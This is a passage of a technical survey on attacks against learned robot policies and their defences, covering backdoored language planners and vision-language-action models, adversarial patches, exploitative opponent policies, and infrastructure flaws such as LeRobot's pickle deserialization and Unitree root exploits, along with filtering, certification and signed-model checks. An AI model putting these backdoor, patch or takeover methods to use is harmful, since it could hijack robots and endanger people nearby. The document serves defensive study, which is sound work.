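In some robots, a large language model above the controller turns a request such as "clean the kitchen" into a list of steps, which other software converts into commands. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a fine-tuned planner of this kind produced harmful sequences of actions after a particular harmless-looking command or a cue in the robot's surroundings. MuTRAP, a paper at the robotics conference IROS 2026, demonstrated a compromised language planner on a mobile robot.

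In such a robot, the walking or driving policy can be free of backdoors and still carry out a dangerous command from the planner. If the planner tells the robot to move forward at the top of a staircase, the policy handles this like any other forward command. An integrator who examines only the control policy would therefore miss a backdoor in the planner, which decides where the robot goes.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and distillation

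Retraining from random weights, with clean data and software, removes any backdoor that exists only in the weights, so it works against every attack in this section. But the integrator has to retrain every network that came from outside. The users in the world-model experiments trained their controllers from scratch and still got the backdoor, because they had kept the downloaded world model. Few users could afford to retrain a large VLA from scratch.

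Partial retraining gives mixed results. Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the modules in an INFUSE model, and the attack success rate fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Riaño and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned world models with clean data, using an arm-reaching task for the planner and the walking task for the trained controller.

| Repair | Planner's success, without and with trigger | Controller's score, without and with trigger |
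|---|---|---|
| None | 78% and 10.6% | 961 and 42 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 81% and 8% | 946 and 24 |
| Attention distillation | 67% and 5% | 953 and 42 |

Fine-tuning weakened the attacker's control over the planner, reducing the share of triggered actions that pointed closely in the target direction from 95% to 39%. But the arm still failed its task almost every time the trigger was present. In the trained controller, fine-tuning did not weaken the attacker's control at all.

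Fine-tuning with a much higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, removed the backdoor but also cut the controller's normal performance by about 30%. The controller then scored 648 with the trigger and 670 without it. When the user had little clean data, the same learning rate ruined both clean and poisoned world models.

Attention distillation, a repair method, differs from the distillation described earlier. Its teacher is a briefly fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, and its student starts from the suspect weights, so both begin with the backdoor. A student that starts from random weights is less likely to acquire the backdoor, because it learns only how the teacher responds to the observations the integrator supplies. If none of those observations contains the trigger, the student's training data includes no examples of the backdoor behavior. None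 of these attack papers tested distillation into a student with random starting weights.

A trigger that is an everyday object, such as a blue mug, may appear in an integrator's training data by chance. If the integrator fine-tunes a model backdoored with INFUSE on human demonstrations that include the mug, the recorded movements are correct and should teach the model to ignore it. If the integrator instead distils the model using the same scenes, the backdoored model supplies the movements, and the student learns the wrong ones.

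## Attacks through sensor readings and other agents

An attacker can make a policy misbehave by changing the observations it acts on, without touching its weights, its training data or the software around it. The attacker might tamper with a sensor signal, put a printed pattern in front of the camera, or move their own robot or vehicle into view. These attacks don't require a backdoor, because ordinary training leaves policies vulnerable to them.

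### Small changes to every reading

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an adversary ν to the decision process described earlier. When the world is in state s, the adversary shows the policy a false state ν(s). The policy chooses its action from the false state, and the world then moves on from the true one. The adversary wants the policy's expected return to be as low as possible, but can only choose false states close to the truth, typically those in the set

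$$B_\epsilon(s)=\{\hat{s}:\ |\hat{s}_i-s_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every reading } i\}$$

where ε is the attacker's budget. Ordinary models of sensor noise don't cover this case. They give each observation a fixed probability in each state, which suits a noisy gyroscope but not somebody who picks the worst reading every time.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a policy with one output that is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker changes reading i by δ_i, the output changes by

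$$|\Delta a|=\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|\le\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

The attacker reaches this limit by adding ε to every reading with a positive weight and subtracting ε from the rest. With 48 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the output can shift by 0.02 × 48 × 0.5 = 0.48. On the Go1, which multiplies outputs by 0.2, that would move a joint's target by 0.096 radians, or 5.5 degrees.

Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is 0.02 × 0.5 × √48, or about 0.07, so the attacker does about seven times as much damage as noise. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which gives a ratio of about 388. Good results in tests with random sensor noise are therefore weak evidence that a policy will withstand an attack.

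For very small changes to its inputs, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so anyone who has the network's weights can calculate how strongly each input affects the output at a given moment. Sandy Huang and colleagues used this method to attack game-playing policies in 2017, and *RoAd-RL* (2026) credits them with the first systematic demonstration. Later attacks refine the perturbation over several rounds, change only a few readings, or keep the changes consistent over time to make them harder to detect.

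### Why errors grow or fade

A robot's action affects its next observation, so one wrong action can lead to another. Suppose that false readings make a robot lean a further 0.1 degrees at every step, and that a fraction k of the existing lean remains after the policy's correction:

$$x_{t+1}=k\,x_t+0.1$$

If k is 0.9, the lean settles at 1 degree and disappears when the attack stops. If k is 1.1, the lean passes 16 degrees after 30 steps, which takes 0.6 seconds on a robot that acts 50 times a second. Both can happen on the same robot, because a policy that easily corrects a small lean may be unable to correct a large one. Feedback also works only if the sensors measure the error correctly, so an attacker who falsifies the tilt reading can hide the lean from the policy.

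*AD²* (2026) describes the same cascade in self-driving software and notes that few researchers have studied attacks on complete driving systems in closed loop. According to Liu and colleagues, when a robot uses a world model, a small error in the estimated state can compound in the predicted futures and again when the robot acts on them.

The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an adversary against humanoid motion policies and penalises it for every step on which it attacks, so it learns to save its perturbations for when the robot is most vulnerable. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of small disturbances that would defeat learned controllers for four-legged robots. In simulation and on a real robot, these sequences defeated even state-of-the-art controllers that coped well with noise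 and shoves. The Go1's survival of three kicks is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a well-chosen sequence.

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent these attacks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of the task being done safely. The attacker trains a substitute policy on these recordings and searches for perturbations that mislead the substitute. But the attacker still has to read and alter the victim's observation at every control step, which usually requires having already broken into the robot's computer.

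### From a base model to its descendants

An attacker without access to a robot's internal systems can still change part of what its camera records. One way is to use an adversarial patch, which is a pattern, often printed, whose colours the attacker has optimised to mislead a neural network. When an integrator builds on a public vision-language-action model (VLA), the attacker can develop the patch on the base model without time pressure. The patch is then useful only if it still works after the integrator fine-tunes the model.

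Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this in simulation. They optimised each patch to change the vision network's internal description of the scene as much as possible and to break its match with the written instruction. The patches covered about 5% of the image. For each of three fine-tuned VLAs, they made one patch using the fine-tuned model and another using only its base model. The table gives the share of LIBERO tasks that failed, averaged over the four task sets.

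| Fine-tuned model | No patch | Patch of random noise | Patch made on the base model | Patch made on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 75% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 30% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 24% | 46% |

Xu and colleagues compare the transferred patches with no patch. A patch of random noise is a fairer comparison, because any patch hides part of the scene. Compared with random noise, the transferred patches, which were made with knowledge of the base model, raised the failure rate by 28 percentage points for OpenVLA, 15 for OpenVLA-OFT (OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method) and only about 4 for π0. The last two models also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and the researchers put a separate patch in each camera's view, which would be hard to do in a real room.

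*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch designed to transfer between models. In the most striking result, it cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO task sets from 98.25% to 5.75%. That patch came from a copy of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on one of those sets. A patch made on the original OpenVLA reduced the same model's success to 40.25%. It also reduced average success from 97% to 61.5% on four OpenVLA-OFT models, each fine-tuned on a single task set. That is a failure rate of 38.5%, not far from the 30% in the table. The paper calls the tests with the original model "physical", apparently because that model's training data came from real robots, but they seem to have taken place in simulation.

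Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes OpenVLA's vision network, so a patch that confuses this network in the base model should often confuse it in a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning on private data weakens such an attack, but the results for OpenVLA show that an integrator can't rely on fine-tuning for protection.

### Patches, objects and false signals

Many optimised patches end up looking like robots. Those in *VLA-Hijack* (2026) have visible joints, metallic surfaces and grippers. Xu and colleagues noticed the same resemblance and suspect that the vision networks have become too sensitive to robot arms, which appear in nearly every training image.

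Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, added an ordinary-looking second arm to the simulated scene. OpenVLA's success rates on the four task sets fell from 53–78% to 1–7%, and π0's fell from 85–95% to 25–61%. The attack needed no optimised pattern, so two robots working side by side might cause the same failure by accident.

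A digital attack writes exact pixel values into the image, whereas a physical patch has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light. In a physical test by Wang and colleagues, an arm running OpenVLA had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attack meant to steer a vehicle to a place the attacker chooses. The researchers instructed a physical test vehicle to keep going straight and showed it patches on a phone screen. In one test environment, a "left" patch turned the steering 20.5 degrees to the left on average, a "right" patch turned it 13.1 degrees to the right, and a "straight" patch brought it back to near zero. A screen would give the attacker more control than a printed poster because the pattern can change as the vehicle moves.

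Other driving policies were harder to mislead with patches. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. Digital perturbations badly degraded a planner called GTRS-Dense, but a patch designed for physical use lowered its score by at most 3.3%. *Off the Rails* attributes this to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, not to general robustness in the planner. The digital results alone would overstate what a bystander can do to this planner.

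Attackers can also feed false signals to other sensors. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so well-timed pulses from an attacker's laser can look like an obstacle. A satellite receiver can lock on to counterfeit signals that give the wrong position. Liu and colleagues point out that a planner using a world model would then predict every future from a false starting point. Experiments provide less evidence for such attacks on learned policies than for camera patches. A walking policy like the Go1's uses neither a camera nor a satellite receiver, so it is not exposed to patches or false positions.

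### Opponents that exploit a finished policy

An attacker can also mislead a policy while every sensor reading stays accurate. Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2019 with simulated humanoids that competed in simple games. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent learned to win by adopting strange postures, often on the ground, that made the victim stumble. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this kind of attack from those that falsify observations, because the opponent changes the world and the victim observes the change correctly.

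The best-known example is an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These opponents play Go badly but cause KataGo to make serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided.

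KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new opponents still beat the retrained networks. One won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 by repeatedly getting it to give away two stones, a different weakness from the original one. This opponent was less effective when KataGo searched more positions before each move.

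These experiments matter for reused policies because the attackers needed a copy of the victim's policy to practise against, and anyone can download a public driving or walking policy. They can then train an opponent against it in private for as long as they like. This attack works on a finished policy, whereas SCAB, in which a training partner loses on purpose, requires the attacker to take part in the victim's training. Nobody has shown how well the attack would work in traffic, where another driver can make far fewer strange moves than a simulated humanoid.

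### Showing a backdoor trigger to a real robot

In simulation, researchers can write a backdoor's trigger directly into the robot's observations. An attacker in a real building can leave a patterned patch on the floor for the camera to pick up, but can't control the robot's other sensors.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*. The robot's policy receives a camera image and 36 lidar distances, and sets the forward speed and turning rate. The same patch is therefore accompanied by different lidar readings in different places. Suppose a neuron activates the backdoor when its total input exceeds 4. If the patch contributes 5 and the lidar contributes between −3 and 3, the backdoor works only when the lidar's contribution is above −1. If all values in that range are equally likely, this happens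 two-thirds of the time.

The DGBA attack trains the policy to respond to a family of patches. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, produces patches to suit the current camera image. The training software then varies their size and brightness and sometimes covers part of them. The attacker inserts them only into the 5% of training steps where the choice of action matters most. After training in simulation, the researchers printed one patch and put it on the floor along the real robot's route. Attack success rate here means the share of trials in which the robot then took the action the attacker had chosen, such as turning left or stopping.

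| Attack | Reached the goal without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | n/a |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

When the researchers replaced the family of patches with a single fixed patch, DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4%. They attribute the difference to the changing lidar readings. This is plausible, but they did not test the attack with the lidar removed or its readings held constant. Training on many patches would also prepare the policy for changes in lighting and viewpoint, which could explain the difference. SleeperNets may have done badly for another reason, since Rathbun and colleagues found that it rarely worked with continuous actions even in simulation. The paper also doesn't give the number of trials.

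DGBA needs more access than its stated threat model allows. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data, but their procedure trains the policy directly on the attacker's chosen actions. A hired training firm could do that, but a data supplier probably couldn't.

Even the weaker attacks are a concern if the robot passes the patch more than once. If each pass independently has a 34.5% chance of activating the backdoor, the chance that it activates at least once in three passes would be 72%.

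### Robust training

The simplest way to make a policy harder to mislead is to make it less sensitive to its inputs. Halving the weights in the 48-input example halves the largest possible shift, from 0.48 to 0.24. It also halves the policy's response to a real stumble, which is why greater robustness tends to reduce performance.

In adversarial training, a policy learns to earn its reward while an adversary alters its observations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how hard it is to choose the adversary's strength. If the adversary is too strong, the task becomes impossible and the policy learns nothing, and if it is too weak, the policy gains little protection. Integrators should also check what a developer means by "robust", because the term often refers to worst-case physics, such as slippery floors. Training for varying friction, like the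 Go1's, doesn't prepare a policy for false readings.

Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's vision network, so that its output for a scene with a patch would match the original network's output for the same scene without one. The average failure rate under their own attack fell from 100% to 66%, but it was still 91% on the hardest task set. Without a patch, the failure rate rose by less than two percentage points.

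### Detecting patches and certifying actions

Wang and colleagues use the robot's joint sensors to check the camera. Their software calculates from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the image and compares this with where the vision network finds robot-like features. If the two don't match, the software hides the suspicious regions from the network. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rates under patch attacks from 0–10% to 42–75%. On the real arm, the defence detected the patch in all 20 trials, and the arm completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence.

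Patches designed to evade the detector also did less damage. The method does not protect against a patch that disguises only the object the robot should pick up. It also depends on accurate joint readings, so an intruder who can falsify them could defeat it.

A certified defence offers a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The bound of 0.48 in the linear example is a simple certificate. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, provide one for VLAs under the assumption that the patch fits within a square of known size. The defence works in three steps:

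1. It covers one region of the image and computes the policy's action.
2. It keeps that region covered and covers a second one as well, trying every position in a fixed set and computing the action each time.
3. If all these actions are close enough to the first, the robot carries out the first action. Otherwise, the software starts again with a different first region.

The positions are spaced closely enough that one of the second covers must hide the whole patch. An action that passes is therefore close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch hidden. If no action passes, the robot carries out the most consistent one, but without a certificate.

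The proof covers the consistency of the actions. It guarantees task success only if actions this close to the patch-free ones always complete the task. With 64 positions, each decision also requires running the VLA 66 to 4,161 times. The researchers set the tolerance so that up to half of attack-free runs could go uncertified.

In simulated patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT with this defence completed 94% of its tasks, all with a certificate for the whole run. π0 with the defence completed 83.5% of its tasks, including 61.75% with a certificate. On a physical arm running π0.5, the patch reduced successes from nine to four in ten trials. The defence raised successes to six, of which three were certified.

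## Attacks on the computers that run the policy

An intruder who has broken into the robot's computer can change an action after the policy has chosen it, or replace the policy altogether. Hiding an adversarial patch from the camera does not prevent either attack.

### The deployed layout

In the simplest layout, one onboard computer reads the sensors, runs the policy and sends joint targets to the motor controllers. Large VLAs often need a bigger computer than the robot can carry, so LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, can run the policy on a separate machine. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a client program on the robot that sends observations to a policy server. The server returns a batch of actions, and the client executes them while the server computes the next batch. Hugging Face reports that robots finish tasks about twice as fast this way, with a similar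 success rate.

Middleware carries messages between the robot's programs, for example from the camera software to the policy. Most commercial robots also have an update channel for new software, and many connect to a fleet service, a cloud system that monitors or commands many machines.

| Part | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could replace or inject | Does the policy's quality still matter? |
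|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | Weights, settings, camera images | Weights, settings, controller code, joint targets | No |
| Remote policy server | Observations, weights | Weights, actions | No, though onboard software may reject extreme actions |
| Middleware | Observations, commands | False readings or joint targets | Only against false readings |
| Motor controllers | Joint angles, torques | Targets, stiffness, torque limits | No |
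| Update channel | Firmware, model files | Altered or outdated versions of either | Not if the update replaces the policy |
| Fleet service | Video, maps, location | High-level commands, such as a destination | Partly, since the policy still controls how the robot moves |

### The LeRobot policy server

The best-documented flaw in software for serving robot policies is CVE-2026-25874 in LeRobot. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.) According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), versions through 0.5.1 used pickle to decode messages from the network. Pickle data can contain instructions that run when a program loads it. The connection was not encrypted and the software did not check who sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the policy server could run their own code on it.

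The robot's client program had the same weakness, because it unpickled the actions the server returned. An intruder who took over the server could then take over every robot that requested actions from it. Training the policy well or distributing it in a signed safetensors file would not have prevented this, because the attack came through the messages between the server and the robot.

VulnCheck, a security company, rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. An attacker needs no password and no help from a user to exploit it. The score leaves out anything a hijacked arm might do, because VulnCheck recorded no impact on systems beyond the vulnerable one and left the optional safety rating blank.

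The maintainers knew about the problem for months. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji told them about it in December 2025. They acknowledged the risk in January 2026 and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite because the original was "more experimental". Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said deployment security had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had mainly been a research and prototyping tool. That explanation is fair for use on a laboratory bench, but people also use LeRobot to run policies on full-size humanoids.

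Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and confirmed it on version 0.4.3. He noticed that the developers had added code comments to make a security scanner ignore the unsafe calls. VulnCheck reserved the CVE number on 6 February, dates public disclosure to 27 February, and published the full record on 23 April. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed the flaw as having a proof of concept, a lower category than active exploitation.

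VulnCheck said that a fix was planned for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), describes new models and benchmarks but does not mention the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, was last changed on 16 July and still lists no fixed version. It lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, so 0.6.0 may well contain the fix, but neither page confirms this. An integrator should check how the installed version decodes messages before letting other machines connect to it.

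### Root access to Unitree robots

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, encrypted with built-in keys that Makris had already published. An attacker within range could hide commands in the settings, and the robot would run them as root, with full control of its operating system. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby.

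Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Relations with researchers seem to have improved since then. Olivier Laflamme writes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) that Unitree opened a security response centre in November 2025 and answered his reports promptly.

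In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two more ways to get root access to the G1 EDU, the developer edition of Unitree's G1 humanoid. One works over the local network and the other starts with Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the Bluetooth attack needed a secret key for the target robot. Until Unitree corrected this in July, its cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid account, whether or not they owned the robot. Laflamme showed the attack spreading from one robot to another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room.

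Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The firmware reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this himself.

These findings matter for pretrained policies because the computer that Laflamme took over controls the G1's movement. Root access normally lets an intruder change any file on a computer, including a policy's weights. Unless something else checks the policy as it loads, an intruder could replace it after delivery with one that the integrator's acceptance tests never covered. None of the researchers reported replacing a policy, so this is an inference from the level of access. An intruder with root access can already move the robot directly, but a backdoored policy could remain after the integrator had fixed the original vulnerability and removed any malicious programs.

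### Middleware and ROS 2

In ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to them. The messages usually travel over DDS (Data Distribution Service), a middleware standard. By default, programs on the same network find each other automatically and do not check each other's identity. ROS 2 has a security layer that gives each program a key and a list of permitted topics, but developers have to switch it on. In the layer's permissive mode, a program whose key is missing still starts, but without protection.

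Suppose a policy publishes joint targets 50 times a second, and a motor controller running 1,000 times a second follows whichever target arrived last. An intruder on the network publishes a different target one millisecond after each target from the policy. The controller then follows the policy's target for one of every 20 cycles and the intruder's for the other 19. Retraining the policy would not help, because the intruder's messages go straight to the motor controller.

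The Unitree Go2 had a flaw of this general kind. *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes firmware that accepted certain DDS messages without authentication. Anyone on the robot's network could send it a program, which the robot stored and linked to a button on the handheld controller. The program ran as root when the operator pressed the button, and the link survived a restart.

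Laflamme expects this flaw to remain in the Go2's EDU edition because developers buy that edition to run their own software, though he says this could change. The people most likely to install a third party's walking policy may therefore end up with the more vulnerable robot.

Some robots can also be reached from the public internet. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2019), DeMarinis and colleagues found more than 100 reachable systems running the original ROS, which has no built-in authentication. With the owner's consent, they viewed camera images from one university's robot and moved it. The count covers exposed systems, not attacks, and predates the wide adoption of ROS 2.

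### Updates and fleet services

An attacker who controls the update channel can install a new policy without breaking into each robot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, outsiders could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update, and the robot would accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree product on sale in February 2026. At that time, no publicly documented method could deliver such an update without the owner's knowledge, so the attacker still needed access to the robot or a cooperative owner.

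The underlying mistake was to rely on encryption to prove where an update came from. A robot has to hold the key that decrypts its updates, and anyone who extracts that key may also be able to encrypt an altered update. A digital signature avoids this problem because the robot holds only the public key.

Signatures alone do not stop a rollback, in which the attacker installs an older, genuine version with a known flaw. Laflamme and a colleague put firmware V1.1.7 on their own Go2 robot because the UniPwn exploit still worked on that version, although V1.1.11 was available that same week. They owned the robot, but a thief or a dishonest repair shop would have the same physical access.

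An attacker can also roll back only part of a package. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the H1's walking policy and lowers the action scale in the settings file from 0.5 to 0.25 to match. If the attacker restores the old settings file but leaves the new weights in place, every movement away from the default pose doubles. Both files have valid signatures, so the robot has to check that they belong to the same release.

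A mistake in a fleet's cloud service can affect many machines. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums, each of which held a certificate to identify itself to the company's cloud service. The certificates gave far too many permissions, and a researcher used one extracted from his own vacuum to control a second vacuum he owned. Over 24 hours in one cloud region, he also saw about 674,000 serial numbers that gave replies associated with the command feature, though this does not show that anyone took over those machines. Shark fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July 2026.

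### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker can alter weights after they have loaded, without touching the file. The best-known method, Rowhammer, repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells until electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row.

The effect of flipping a bit in a weight depends on which bit it is. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage, since one flip can change a weight by at most half the range of possible values.

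Even so, a few well-chosen bit flips can disable a network with 8-bit weights. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searched an image-recognition network for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. *TBT* (2020), by the same researchers, used 84 flips to plant a backdoor in a network, which then assigned 92% of images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen category.

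Those experiments changed the bits in software, whereas *GPUHammer* (2025) produced real Rowhammer flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. In the worst case, a single flip reduced a network's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker's program had to run on the same card as the victim's. That could happen on a rented policy server, but on a robot's own computer it would mean the attacker had already broken in. All three are laboratory results on image classifiers, so they don't show how a walking policy or a VLA would respond. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips and would have stopped the *GPUHammer* attack, but it somewhat reduces speed.

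### Theft of weights

Stealing a policy fine-tuned on private data exposes the owner's work and gives the thief white-box access, which makes the patch and opponent attacks described earlier easier. Theft hardly matters for a published base model, since anyone can download the weights.

There is little public evidence about how often people steal weights from robots. The Hacker News lists theft of model files as a possible result of the LeRobot flaw, but does not report a case. Better data exists for phones. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the Android apps they identified as using machine learning left their models unprotected. They also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did use protection. Encrypting weights on disk gives only limited protection, because software must decrypt them before it can run them.

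Vehicle computers are harder to break into, but it is possible. At a security conference in 2023, Werling, Kühnapfel and Jacob showed that briefly disturbing the supply voltage of Tesla's Autopilot computer gave them root access, which let them extract arbitrary code and user data. The attack required physical access to the circuit board, which a car's owner or a scrapyard has.

A small policy is easier to steal unnoticed than a large one. A walking policy with 200,000 four-byte weights is 0.8 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. A seven-billion-parameter VLA with two-byte weights is 14 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of 10 megabits a second would take about three hours, long enough for someone watching the network to notice.

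### Separating networks and authenticating messages

Manufacturers often rely on the customer's network to keep attackers away from a robot. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a 2026 flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms. Anyone who could reach one service on the arm's controller could run commands on it without a password. The company released a patch and said it does not design its products to be reachable directly from the internet. However, an infected office computer on the same local network could still reach the arm. Putting robots on a separate network that allows only necessary connections would block that route, but not attacks through Bluetooth or a flawed cloud service.

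The database of the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, includes 255 robot-specific flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of them (65.5%) could be attacked over a network with no login and no action by a user. The group found evidence of a fix for only about half of the 255. The database covers only disclosed flaws, so it partly reflects which robots researchers can afford to buy.

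Authenticated transport makes each side prove its identity before the other accepts its messages. It would have kept strangers away from LeRobot's policy server, but a hijacked robot with valid credentials could still have attacked the server. The developers therefore also need to replace pickle with a format that cannot carry code. The Shark certificates show why a robot's credentials should let it request actions for itself and nothing else.

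### Extending boot and update checks to the model

Secure boot checks software in stages as a computer starts. Code built into the processor checks the signature on the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the core of the operating system. On many embedded computers, the standard checks end there. Integrators tend to store the policy's weights and settings in an ordinary data folder because they update them more often than the firmware. An intruder could replace the policy in that folder and restart the robot, and secure boot would not detect the change.

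An integrator can extend the chain by putting the policy on a read-only part of the disk whose contents the operating system checks against a signed hash whenever it reads them. Alternatively, the controller can check a signed list of hashes before loading anything. As with a publisher's signature, the list has to cover every file the controller loads. Secure boot must also cover the checking program, or an intruder with root access could remove the check.

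Signed updates and rollback protection often don't cover the model. A robot can store the lowest acceptable firmware version in a hardware counter that only goes up, and refuse anything older, but that counter does not cover a model that is downloaded separately. Giving the weights, settings and controller code one signed release number, with its own counter, would stop both the full rollback and the mismatched H1 files described above.

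All these checks examine files, so they miss weights that change in memory while the robot is running. To catch such changes, the controller can rehash the loaded weights at intervals. At one gigabyte a second, this takes 0.8 milliseconds for the small walking policy, well within a 20-millisecond control step, but 14 seconds for the VLA. A robot arm can do a lot of damage in that time, so a large model also needs error-correcting memory or a check of a few layers at a time. An intruder with root access could falsify the result if the check ran on the same computer. This would be much harder if a separate security processor read the weights directly.

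## Testing a policy for backdoors and removing them

An integrator who can't rule out tampering can still test how the policy behaves. The bound of about 0.1% given earlier for 3,000 trials without a failure comes from a simple formula. If episodes are independent and the policy fails in a share p of them, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

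$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes 10,000 test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.0003, but only for the mix of situations in the test. If a trigger appears in a share q of episodes, the chance of meeting it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A trigger such as a blue mug that appears in one episode out of 500 would almost certainly turn up in 10,000 episodes. If the attacker chose a pattern that no tester would think of using, q is zero, and running more episodes doesn't help.

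It is worth testing a policy with many everyday objects. Splitting 10,000 episodes among 200 objects leaves 50 for each, which is plenty to detect one, such as a mug, that makes nearly every attempt fail.

Feeding the policy random observations is much less promising. The InfrectroRL switch in the earlier example activates only when the total error across the trigger inputs is less than 0.02. With three trigger inputs, a random observation activates it about once in 750,000 tries. With ten, the odds are about one in 3.5 × 10²³, and a computer testing a million observations a second would take about 11 billion years on average to activate it.

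### Filtering the observations

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bharti and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and clean its inputs instead:

1. The defender runs the policy in a place without triggers and records the observations.
2. The defender finds the directions in which these observations vary most. Together they form the "safe subspace".
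3. During operation, software projects each new observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it.

If the columns of U are the safe directions, the policy receives

$$s'=UU^{\top}s$$

Suppose two sensors always agree in ordinary use, so clean readings lie on the line where the two are equal. If an attacker changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), projecting onto that line restores (0.5, 0.5). The projection doesn't correct a change to (0.9, 0.9), because those readings still agree.

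The method needs neither the weights nor a reward. Its guarantee assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace and that the defender has enough clean observations, a number proportional to

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

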